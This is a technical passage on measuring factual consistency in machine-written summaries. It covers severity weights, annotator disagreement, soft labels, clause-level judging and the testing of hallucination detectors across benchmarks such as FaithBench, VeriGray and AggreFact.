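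PolyTope scores also measure much more than consistency. BART, the best of the ten summarisers in the study, made 254 errors. Of these, 135 were irrelevant material taken from the article and 115 were omissions. Only two were inaccuracies, so its score of 89 shows almost nothing about how consistent its summaries were.

The levels that work for translation may also be too coarse for factual errors. MQM's minor errors are largely matters of style, but unsupported claims rarely are. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) graded severity in text simplification, where a model rewrites a passage to make it easier to read. The sample was 100 statements that an automatic checker had flagged as unsupported. Of the 49 with inserted information, 46 were severe, meaning that they introduced a new idea. Of the 49 with substituted information, 45 were severe, meaning that they substantially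 altered the main idea. When over 90% of errors fall into the top level, a weighted score is almost the same as a plain count. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the milder errors of newer models might spread more evenly over the scale.

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) divide factual errors into major and minor ones. They gave AI agents a short overview of a published research paper, along with its tables, figures and references, and had them write the full paper. A language model then compared each claim with the original. It graded contradictions as major if they involved, for example, a wrong number, a fabricated result or a wrong description of the method, and as minor if the claim was only too sweeping or imprecise. A second model rechecked the contradictions to remove false alarms.

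The headline results count only major contradictions, giving minor ones a weight of 0. Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 major contradictions per paper, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4. The researchers checked 97 of them by hand and found that 96% were genuine. This supports the counts, but it doesn't test whether the errors were correctly graded as major, since a genuine error can be minor.

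The type of error in a medical answer doesn't settle how serious it is. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory and checked the answers against European guidelines. A clinical expert confirmed 59 distinct errors among the flagged claims. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Six cited a guideline passage for something it doesn't contain, which the researchers consider the most dangerous type. They didn't weight the errors by severity, and a single weight for each type would be crude. For example, two answers defined an episode of fast atrial rhythm as starting at 175 beats per minute instead of 170, which makes no difference to a patient at 190 but reclassifies one at 172.

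### Who sets the weights

The library example has the same difficulty. Suppose that objectors have a fixed period from the date of the vote in which to challenge it. A campaigner who believes the vote took place on 5 May may file two days late and lose the case, whereas the campaigner already knows whether anyone plans to sue. The council's lawyer knows the date of the vote but may set money aside for a lawsuit that nobody is planning. Someone who borrows books there needs neither fact. They might weight the errors like this:

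| Reader | Wrong date | Invented lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 5 | 1 |
| Council's lawyer | 1 | 5 |
| Borrower | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the only error in one summary is the wrong date, and the only error in another is the lawsuit. The campaigner should prefer the second summary, and the lawyer should prefer the first. The average weights give both summaries the same score, which is right only for the borrower, who doesn't mind either error.

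Whoever knows what the text is for should therefore set the weights. A hospital or newspaper can set them for its own summaries and test them by asking its readers which of two faulty summaries they prefer. *AgenticFinBench* similarly compared its deductions with financial experts' preferences. This is a better way to choose weights than looking for those that keep a ranking stable, because a stable ranking can still be wrong for the reader.

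A public benchmark has no particular reader, so it should publish the errors themselves, but it can still separate clearly serious errors from clearly harmless ones. A summary that says the council voted to keep the library open would mislead all three readers, and most people would call that error serious without knowing who the reader was.

### Benign and questionable errors

Weights presuppose a list of errors. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, studied summaries for which that list is itself in dispute. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked suspect spans in summaries by ten language models and gave each span one of three labels:

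- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the reader would not welcome.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary with no marked spans counts as consistent. A summary with several labels takes the worst one, and the labels from mildest to worst are benign, questionable and unwanted. The summary about Zac Goldsmith gives the year as "2016", which is correct but isn't in the article. That addition would probably be benign, since a reader might be glad to have it.

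Agreement fell as the comparison took in the borderline labels:

| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| consistent against unwanted | 0.748 |
| consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
| consistent or benign, questionable, and unwanted as three classes | 0.58 |

Even these figures are probably higher than independent annotators would reach, because the annotators discussed their disagreements after a first round of working alone. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and the discussion raised it considerably, although annotators could keep their original labels if they felt confident.

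How the models compare also depends on which labels count as errors. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated, with the model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2, tied) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7, tied) |
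| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to seventh because its summaries contained many additions that readers could accept. The last column suits a publisher who wants nothing that isn't in the source, and the first suits a reader who only wants to avoid being misled. The exact ranks could easily change, because the percentages are based on 61 summaries per model and only three summaries separate Claude from Phi-3-mini in the last column. The difference in benign additions is more reliable, since counting them adds 13 faulty summaries for Claude and three for Phi-3-mini.

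Bao and colleagues deliberately selected difficult summaries, on which five automatic detectors had disagreed, and kept only passages with at least seven such summaries out of ten. These rates therefore apply to hard cases, and GPT-4o's rate on everyday text would be much lower than 39.3%. The selection also makes agreement between annotators look worse than it would on a random sample.

Choosing summaries on which five detectors disagree also makes detectors look worse, because at least one of the five must be wrong about each summary. The best balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 57.7%, for GPT-4 Turbo, only a little better than guessing. Selection only partly explains the low scores, since the three MiniCheck models took no part in choosing the summaries and still scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores reflect what was hard then.

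### Outside knowledge and ambiguous wording

Ding and colleagues object that "benign" depends on what a reader welcomes and "questionable" depends on who is asked. Their benchmark, VeriGray, replaces the two labels with categories based on the cause of the uncertainty. Out-Dependent, described above, covers sentences that need outside knowledge, such as the one about the green jacket. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied that knowledge. A sentence is Ambiguous if it or the document has more than one plausible reading and the readings lead to different labels.

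Two summaries from FaithBench show what the new categories change. One article says that this is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and its summary gives the year as 2014. All the FaithBench annotators labelled this consistent, but VeriGray labels it Out-Dependent, because a reader has to know when the 46th prize was awarded. Another article reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". All the FaithBench annotators labelled this unwanted, but VeriGray labels it Ambiguous, because "its" could refer to Turkey or to the jet's own side. The second VeriGray label is debatable, since few readers would think Turkey was warning a jet to leave Syria, but the annotation at least records which word is in dispute.

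In VeriGray, 74% of sentences are faithful and about 15% are clearly unfaithful. Another 9% are Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% are Ambiguous, so a rule on outside knowledge would settle most of the uncertain cases. It wouldn't settle the Ambiguous sentences, which have two meanings.

The rule would still leave some borderline cases, because VeriGray treats knowledge of the language as part of every document, and people can disagree about whether "green jacket" is golfing vocabulary or a fact about the world.

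Ding and colleagues tested detectors in two ways. One test removes the uncertain sentences and measures balanced accuracy on the rest. The other keeps them and ranks the labels from contradicted, through fabricated, Ambiguous and Out-Dependent, to fully supported. For every pair of sentences with different labels, it checks whether the detector scores the more faithful one higher. A wrong order counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and the ranking loss is the average over these pairs.

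| Detector | Balanced accuracy without uncertain sentences | Ranking loss with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the annotators' web pages | 83.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 32.1% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 43.2% |

A detector that gives every sentence the same verdict has a ranking loss of 50%. No detector in this test could reach 0, because the test reduces each answer to faithful or unfaithful, which leaves many pairs tied. Given how common each label is, a detector that accepted every supported sentence and rejected all the others would have a loss of about 17%. GPT-5's 32% is therefore roughly halfway between no skill and the best possible result.

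When Ding and colleagues asked the language models to name the category, the models missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences and usually labelled them faithful, much as GPT-4o had accepted the asteroid's name, Ryugu. Giving GPT-5 the web pages the annotators had saved made its Out-Dependent labels more precise but didn't help it find more of these sentences.

The finer labels were more useful for identifying easy cases. When GPT-5 had the web pages and accepted only the sentences it considered explicitly supported, it accepted over 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A person could then concentrate on the rest. GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

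### Soft labels

Instead of adding categories, a benchmark can record how many annotators object. A soft label is the share of annotators who marked a piece of text as wrong, so with three annotators it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hard label is the majority's decision.

In Mu-SHROOM, the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), teams looked for hallucinations in answers that language models wrote in 14 languages. Its soft labels give the share of annotators who marked each character as hallucinated. Teams had to predict both these shares and the hard labels.

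*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which the source is an image. One text in the data describes a protest banner. All three annotators marked the word "smiley" in the phrase "yellow smiley face", so its characters have the label 1. Two of them marked "mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign", which has the label 2/3. One of the two also marked the preceding word, "includes", which has the label 1/3. Someone, probably the third annotator, marked only parts of the phrase and gave them a different error type.

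The Mu-SHROOM and SHROOM-Visions competitions both use Spearman's correlation to compare a detector's confidence for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. They also measure the overlap between marked spans, using intersection over union. Mu-SHROOM compares the detector's spans with the text that most annotators marked, while SHROOM-Visions compares them with the text that any annotator marked.

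The first sentence of the Harwick summary shows how the choice of span affects each score. Suppose one annotator marks "5", another "5 May" and a third "on 5 May". The "5" then has the label 1, " May" has 2/3, "on " has 1/3, and the other 61 characters have 0. The table gives the scores of three detectors, each of which marks one span with full confidence and nothing else.

| The detector marks | Correlation | Overlap with the majority's span | Overlap with anyone's span |
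|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| "5 May" | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "on 5 May" | 0.998 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The best span depends on the overlap measure. The correlation is highest for the widest span, even though the detector marks all eight characters as equally certain. Matching exactly the share of the three annotators who marked each character would raise the correlation only from 0.998 to 1. Most characters in a text have the label 0, so the correlation depends mainly on separating characters that at least one annotator marked from those that none did. Distinguishing disputed errors from undisputed ones increases it little.

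Vázquez and colleagues write that the correlation rewards "well-calibrated confidence profiles", but Spearman's correlation depends only on order. A detector that gave the three parts of "on 5 May" confidences of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, in the right order, would score a perfect 1, even though it assigned a very low probability of error to all three parts. Testing calibration would require comparing the confidences themselves with the shares.

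If no annotator marked anything in a text, all its labels are 0 and the correlation is undefined. SHROOM-Visions gives a detector a score of 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 otherwise, so the soft score is binary for these texts. Depending on the language, such texts make up 15.5% to 25.5% of the test set, while the competing systems left 30.7% to 46.0% of texts unmarked.

The best systems in SHROOM-Visions reached an average correlation of 0.58 and an average overlap of 0.51 across four languages. When systems also had to name the type of error correctly, the best average correlation was 0.46. Small differences between teams mean little, since the top English system under that measure could have placed anywhere from first to tenth on a different sample of similar texts.

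### Whether to remove disagreement or keep it

*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), an earlier competition, collected five yes-or-no judgements on each text. The number of annotators who saw a hallucination was spread between zero and five, with fewer texts at the higher counts. If hallucinations were clear-cut, nearly every text would have had either no votes or five. The competition still used the majority vote as the correct answer, so a 3–2 split counted for as much as a unanimous vote.

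A split vote can have several causes, and a soft label doesn't distinguish them. An annotator may have overlooked an error, the guidelines may not have said whether outside knowledge was allowed, or the text may have two readings. If only one annotator in three marks a span, that annotator may have been careless or may have read the source more carefully than the others.

The FaithBench annotators agreed much more after discussion, which suggests that many of their initial differences were oversights or misunderstandings, although discussion can also make people defer to a confident colleague. The case for keeping a disagreement is stronger if it remains after annotators have had a chance to correct their mistakes.

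Small groups of annotators also produce splits by chance. If 90% of people would call a span wrong, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). If people are evenly divided, three annotators will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. A label of 1/3 or 2/3 is therefore a rough estimate for any single span, although the average over thousands of spans can be informative. Asking new annotators about the same text can help show whether a particular split is more than chance.

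Huang, He and colleagues (2025), one of the Mu-SHROOM teams, report in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that they labelled the English development set themselves. Their annotations had an average overlap of 0.43 with the official hard labels, and their best annotator reached 0.48. Their best system reached 0.57. They describe this as better than human accuracy, but note that their annotators lacked the original reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. The result is stronger evidence that the labels depend on the instructions than that the system judges errors better than people do.

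The team responded by adding a score that compares a detector with the annotator it matches best. In the Harwick example, "5", "5 May" and "on 5 May" would all score 1, because each exactly matches one annotator's reading. This is fairer to detectors that choose reasonable boundaries, but a detector can also score well by agreeing with the one annotator who made a mistake.

To predict the soft labels, they ran five systems and used the share of systems that marked each character. This raised the correlation by an average of 5% over the 14 languages and lowered the overlap by about as much. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which several language models with different roles simulate a crowd of annotators. It concludes by calling for annotation that handles disagreement better and accounts for severity, which a share of votes can't measure.

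Disagreement between checkers can be useful even when it comes from their mistakes rather than from real ambiguity. In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues had a second language model review claims that the first had accepted. The clinical expert then read 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 that it didn't dispute. The numbers are small, but the gap suggests that someone with limited time should read the disputed claims first.

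The same study also includes disagreements that more careful checking would not resolve. Of 606 flagged claims, 37 followed a different version of the guidelines, and 50 were correct according to another source and not directly contradicted by the guidelines. A doctor deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know which guideline a claim follows and whether it is current. Labelling all 87 claims as errors would hide this information, as would recording only how many annotators objected.

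## How people judge consistency

Researchers test every automatic measure against human judgements, so any fault in those judgements carries over into the test results. Human judgements are reliable if another group of people would give the same answers, and accurate if they identify the real errors and nothing else. Judgements of smaller pieces of text are more reliable, but the evidence that they are also more accurate is much weaker.

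### Ratings and forced choices

A rating from 1 to 5 records more detail than a yes or no, but it isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) compared ratings with best-worst scaling, in which an annotator sees several summaries of one article and picks only the most and least consistent. They used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, each with summaries by four systems, and had three crowd workers judge every set.

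The reliability of judgements of single summaries was measured with Krippendorff's alpha. For comparisons of systems, it was measured with split-half reliability, which divides the annotations into two independent groups and correlates the system scores from one group with those from the other.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DailyMail | Split-half, CNN/DailyMail | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
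| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling, plus the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

In the last row, annotators also rated the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, and the final ranking reflects that rating.

Ratings didn't rank the systems reliably on CNN/DailyMail because the four systems were almost equally good. Their average five-point ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, compared with 2.79 to 3.43 on XSum. Each half of the annotations contains about 150 ratings per system. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 150 has a standard error of about 0.08, so two halves can easily produce different rankings of systems that differ by 0.16 at most. Even the same workers gave different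 ratings when 43 of them repeated their annotations a week later, with an average change of 0.92 on the five-point scale.

Annotators use different parts of a rating scale. A lenient annotator may give only 4s and 5s where a strict one gives 2s to 4s. A forced choice between summaries avoids this problem, because both annotators can still pick the same summary as the best.

The high figures for XSum are less impressive than they look, because with only four systems, one outlier can make a set of judgements seem very reliable. Three of the systems had average ratings within 0.14 of each other, and only BERTSUM was clearly worse. If half of the annotators gave the four systems averages of 3.35, 3.29, 3.43 and 2.79, and the other half gave them 3.43, 3.35, 3.29 and 2.79, each of the top three would change rank, but the correlation would still be 0.94.

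Best-worst scaling also can't show how consistent any single summary is. If all four summaries of the Harwick article have errors, the annotator still has to pick one as the best, and if all four are consistent, the annotator has to pick a worst one arbitrarily. The method therefore suits comparing similar systems, but can't produce a binary label or a share of supported sentences.

### Judging clause by clause

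Krishna, Bransom and colleagues asked whether people agree more about small pieces of a long summary than about the whole. For *LONGEVAL* (2023), they first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 included human judgements of such summaries, with 37 using judgements of whole summaries and six using smaller units.

They then compared the two methods on the same 120 summaries, with three annotators for each. For the whole-summary method, annotators rated summaries of science fiction stories from 1 to 100 and summaries of biomedical papers from 1 to 5. For the other method, the researchers split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and annotators gave each piece, usually a clause, a yes or no. The score was the share of yeses. The table shows the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale.

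| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic. When a five-point scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, each step is worth 25 points, so if two annotators give a 4 and one gives a 5, their scores have a standard deviation of 11.8. An average of many yes-or-no verdicts moves in much smaller steps, and random mistakes in it partly cancel out. If annotators misjudge 10% of clauses at random, their average over 25 clauses has a standard deviation of only 6 points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 25) = 0.06). This is an advantage of small units, but it doesn't help with errors that every annotator overlooks. The largest improvement, on the stories, may also be partly due to different annotators,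 because the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study.

Clause judgements and ratings ranked the human-written summaries and the systems in the same order, but clause judgements gave more precise results. On the biomedical summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for correlations between automatic measures and human scores had an average width of 0.15 with clause judgements and 0.35 with ratings. If that width shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, a researcher would need about five times as many ratings to reach the same precision.

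Judging a summary clause by clause is slow. In a separate test, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, so a summary of 20 clauses would take about 14 minutes. Highlighting the source sentences most likely to be relevant didn't help. Annotators were right 92% of the time with the highlights and 93% without them, and nearly all the annotators the researchers asked said they still had to read the whole source.

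Krishna and colleagues also tested whether annotators could judge only some of the clauses. They compared the resulting scores with those from judging every clause, using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When annotators judged a random half of the clauses, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89, meaning 89% to 94% of pairs kept their order, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

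Reading a sample of clauses works for estimating an average because the sampled clauses resemble the rest, but it doesn't work for a binary label under the all-or-nothing rule, where one wrong clause makes the whole summary inconsistent. If a summary has a single wrong clause, someone who reads a random half of the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it. The summaries in this study contained many errors, so a sample was more likely to include one. Current systems make fewer errors, so sampling is riskier with them.

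### Agreement without accuracy

A group of annotators can agree almost perfectly and still miss many errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used three methods to collect human judgements of 96 language-model summaries of amateur short stories. After removing false alarms, they combined the errors from the three methods and counted 60 faulty summaries.

| Who judged, and how | Agreement (kappa) | Faulty summaries found, of 60 | Good summaries rejected, of 36 |
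|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Three of the researchers, whole summaries, with discussion | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Three other freelancers, whole summaries, with possible errors suggested by GPT-4 | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The last column has zeros because the researchers accepted every error that the first two groups reported. The comparison also can't separate the effect of unit size from that of annotator skill. Still, the group with by far the highest agreement found the fewest faulty summaries.

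Its members evidently noticed the same obvious errors and overlooked the same subtle ones. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught this error. A model's suggestions also led Peisakhovsky and colleagues to the errors they found in supposedly consistent summaries. But suggestions can also mislead people. For example, the freelancers accepted GPT-4's suggestion that a summary was wrong to call a character the victim of a curse, although the character suffers under it throughout the story.

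The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of unit of text. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no judgment on each whole summary, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of them consistent and Upwork freelancers judged 64% consistent. The researchers accepted about half, and after all the checking only 37.5% turned out to be consistent.

Agreement on single sentences isn't always as high as 0.85. For *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022), Koh, Ju and colleagues had three people judge 4,190 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Kappa was 0.52, a little below FRANK's 0.58. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.58 for its fact-checking task and warns that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. *UniSumEval* (2024) found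 that agreement also varies with the domain of the source text, so a low figure may reflect difficult material more than a poor method.

### Do people forgive errors in mostly correct texts?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an "averaging bias" leads annotators to pass faulty summaries. In their account, checking every sentence is tiring, so annotators form an overall impression and call a summary consistent if most of it is right.

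Their evidence is that the mean of a language model's sentence verdicts usually fits the human labels better than the minimum does. Suppose that annotators follow the all-or-nothing rule and the model never errs. The minimum of the model's verdicts then equals the human label, so their correlation is 1, while the mean correlates less well. If the model makes mistakes, both correlations fall, but the minimum's falls faster.

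The table shows this, calculated from their formulas, assuming that annotators apply the rule perfectly to three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an 80% chance of being supported.

| Share of sentences the model misjudges | Correlation of the minimum with the human label | Correlation of the mean with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

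The order of the mean and the minimum, ranked by fit to the labels, reverses at a model error rate of about 15%. If the mean fits at least as well as the minimum when the error rate is lower than that, the annotators weren't following the rule. At higher error rates, the model's mistakes could explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN contains summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and AggreFact-Other contains mostly claims from answers to questions. DiverSumm contains longer summaries of papers, reports, news and meetings. HaluEval contains correct and deliberately false news summaries. The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models.

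| Benchmark | Texts | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

A small gap between the two correlations doesn't prove that annotators were strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect model, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted half-correct summaries. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels came from such annotators.

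The researchers also audited summaries that people had accepted but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% of accepted summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. One annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each benchmark, checking only the sentences that all five models had rejected.

| Benchmark | Rejected sentences reviewed | Confirmed as unsupported |
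|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 27 | 24 (89%) |

Some human labels are plainly wrong. For example, one accepted summary says that Barcelona are six points clear, whereas the article says that the team's manager is six games from the title. But some confirmed sentences contain no false claim for an annotator to overlook. One reads "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", and three of the four examples printed from DiverSumm are similar leftovers, such as a note that the report will be updated.

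It is also uncertain whether the models meet the condition on error rates. On AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5%, and the five models misjudged between 12.2% and 15.9% of the sentences in a sample. But the sample had only 82 usable sentences, and the upper ends of the models' 95% confidence intervals, between 22% and 26%, all exceed the limit. On AggreFact-Other, where the limit is 32.2%, the intervals for three of the five models extend past it. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the calculation gives no limit.

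The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that a model is as likely to reject a supported sentence as to accept an unsupported one. The models were instructed to reject a sentence when in doubt, which probably makes wrongful rejections more common, and these errors distort the minimum most.

### Where the labels came from

The test can only reveal a bias towards averaging if people judged the summaries as wholes. For most of these texts, they didn't.

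No human annotators judged the summaries in *HaluEval*. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and labelled them correct. They then had ChatGPT write two false versions of each and keep the more plausible one, which they labelled hallucinated. Human annotators labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general queries. A summary's label therefore depends only on whether it came from CNN/DailyMail or ChatGPT. If a CNN/DailyMail summary contains an unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the label is still 1, but this doesn't mean an annotator tolerated the error. HaluEval supplies 90% of the texts in the study and its statistically clearest result, but it provides no evidence of how people judge summaries.

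DiverSumm's labels did come from people, but mostly from judgements of smaller pieces. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, built it from three earlier studies:

| Part of DiverSumm | Texts | What people judged | When the text counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and government reports | 293 | each sentence | most annotators give a score of 1 |
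| Chemistry papers | 90 | spans with errors | most annotators give a score of 1 |
| News and meetings | 180 | the whole summary, from 1 to 5 | the rating is 5 |

In the first row, which uses the annotations by Koh and colleagues, an annotator's score is the share of sentences they found consistent. The score is 1 only if they found no faulty sentence, so the conversion applies the all-or-nothing rule to each annotator and then takes a majority vote. DiverSumm also excludes some summaries whose sentence verdicts didn't match the overall score. For the chemistry papers, *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) describes how four chemists highlighted errors in the text. A single postgraduate student gave the ratings in the last row, according to *UniSumm and SummZoo* (2022).

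About two-thirds of DiverSumm's labels (383 of 563) come from sentence or span judgements combined under a strict rule, so an annotator's overall impression of a summary can have little effect on them. The mean still fitted the labels better for three of the five models. Either the 180 whole-summary ratings produced that result, or the mean can do better on this test even when labels follow the strict rule. The published correlations combine all the parts, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

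AggreFact-Other consists almost entirely of labels for claims, sentences or marked spans, and the software that split these texts into sentences often broke them into fragments. In a sample of 25 texts, the annotator found that 33 of 61 supposed sentences were unclear or incomplete. The error rates exclude these fragments, but the correlations appear to include them. When a model rejects a fragment, the minimum falls to 0 but the mean stays above 0, even if the annotator was right to accept the whole claim.

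The mean and minimum can differ only for a text that mixes supported and unsupported sentences. The annotator found such a mixture in about 4% of the sampled texts, but the models' outputs indicated one in 47% of the benchmark. Even the maximum, which accepts a text if any sentence is supported, matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models. Annotators are unlikely to follow such a rule, so the result on AggreFact-Other is more likely due to poor splitting than to annotators averaging over sentences.

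In AggreFact-CNN, 399 of the 1,017 labels come from whole-summary ratings in SummEval, and most of the others come from error spans or from FRANK's sentence judgements. SummEval's annotators gave ratings rather than a yes or no, so someone who thinks a summary is mostly right can give it a 4, which correctly produces the label "inconsistent". Averaging would therefore cause fewer wrong labels here than if annotators had to choose between yes and no.

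People rated the whole summary in only 579 of the 22,224 cases, always on a five-point scale. The four benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how people answer a yes-or-no question about a whole summary.

### Forgiving errors or overlooking them

The study's supplementary test is better evidence because people judged each sentence as a whole. It compares their labels with the models' verdicts on each sentence's atomic facts. The mean outperformed the minimum by 0.11 to 0.16 on the TofuEval dataset (4,903 sentences) and by 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench (5,367 sentences).

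All five models rejected the same atomic fact in 13.9% of the sentences that people had accepted in TofuEval, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed four errors in TofuEval and five in MSumBench. At those rates, people had accepted an unsupported fact in roughly one in twenty of the sentences they passed. The true figure could be quite different, because the samples are tiny and the count leaves out errors that even one of the five models missed.

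The confirmed errors include a summary sentence that cites Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386, and another that says a measure passed unanimously when the source records only that the ayes had it. The annotator probably overlooked the difference between the resolution numbers, rather than noticing it and deciding that the sentence was close enough.

Overlooked errors can produce the same statistical pattern as forgiven ones. In the earlier example of three-sentence summaries, where each sentence is supported 80% of the time, suppose that annotators reject every summary in which they notice an error but overlook each error half the time. A summary with one error then passes 50% of the time, and one with three errors passes 12.5% of the time. The labels depend on the number of errors, much as an average does, even though the annotators aren't averaging. With a perfect model, the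 mean correlates with these labels at 0.63 and the minimum at 0.62. If the model misjudges 10% of sentences, the correlations are 0.46 and 0.43. These gaps are similar in size to the one on AggreFact-CNN. It is plausible that annotators overlook half of all errors, since the freelancers who judged the story summaries sentence by sentence missed 25 of the 60 faulty ones.

Upwork freelancers who gave a yes or no on each of those story summaries as a whole accepted 64%, and those who judged every sentence accepted 63.5%. The first figure should be clearly higher if people often forgave errors in mostly correct summaries, so the result gives no sign of a large averaging bias. The comparison isn't exact, because a summary failed the first test if two of four people rejected it, but failed the second only if two of three rejected the same sentence. The second test was therefore somewhat harder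 to fail, which could hide some leniency in the first.

How to collect better labels depends on whether annotators forgive errors or overlook them. If they forgive errors, the remedy is to ask for a verdict on each sentence and calculate the summary's label from those verdicts. If they overlook errors, they need more time, better training or a list of possible errors to check, because judging one sentence at a time doesn't ensure that they will notice a wrong digit. A researcher could tell which is happening by having the same annotators judge whole summaries and then showing them the errors in those they had judged consistent. Only annotators who had overlooked an error would change their verdict.

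## Testing automatic measures against human judgements

Researchers judge an automatic measure by how closely its scores match human labels, a test known as meta-evaluation. On some datasets, the measure that ranks first against binary labels ranks last against graded ones. The mix of texts in the test and the cut-off between pass and fail can change the ranking as much as the type of label does.

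### Scores from mixed sources

In 2021, Pagnoni and colleagues used FRANK to compare measures that previously had no common test. They averaged the human judgements of each summary's sentences to get a score from 0 to 1, then correlated these scores with each measure's scores over 2,250 summaries.

A simple correlation over all these summaries is misleading, because 92% of the XSum summaries contain errors and only 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries do. A program that gave every CNN/DailyMail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0, without comparing any summary with its article, would have a correlation of about 0.51 with yes-or-no labels for these summaries and a balanced accuracy of about 76%. A real measure can benefit in the same way if it gives lower scores to short, heavily reworded summaries.

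Partial correlation removes this advantage. Each summary belongs to a group *g*, which is one summariser on one dataset. From each score, subtract the average for its group, and correlate what is left:

partial correlation = correlation of (measure − group average of measure) with (human − group average of human)

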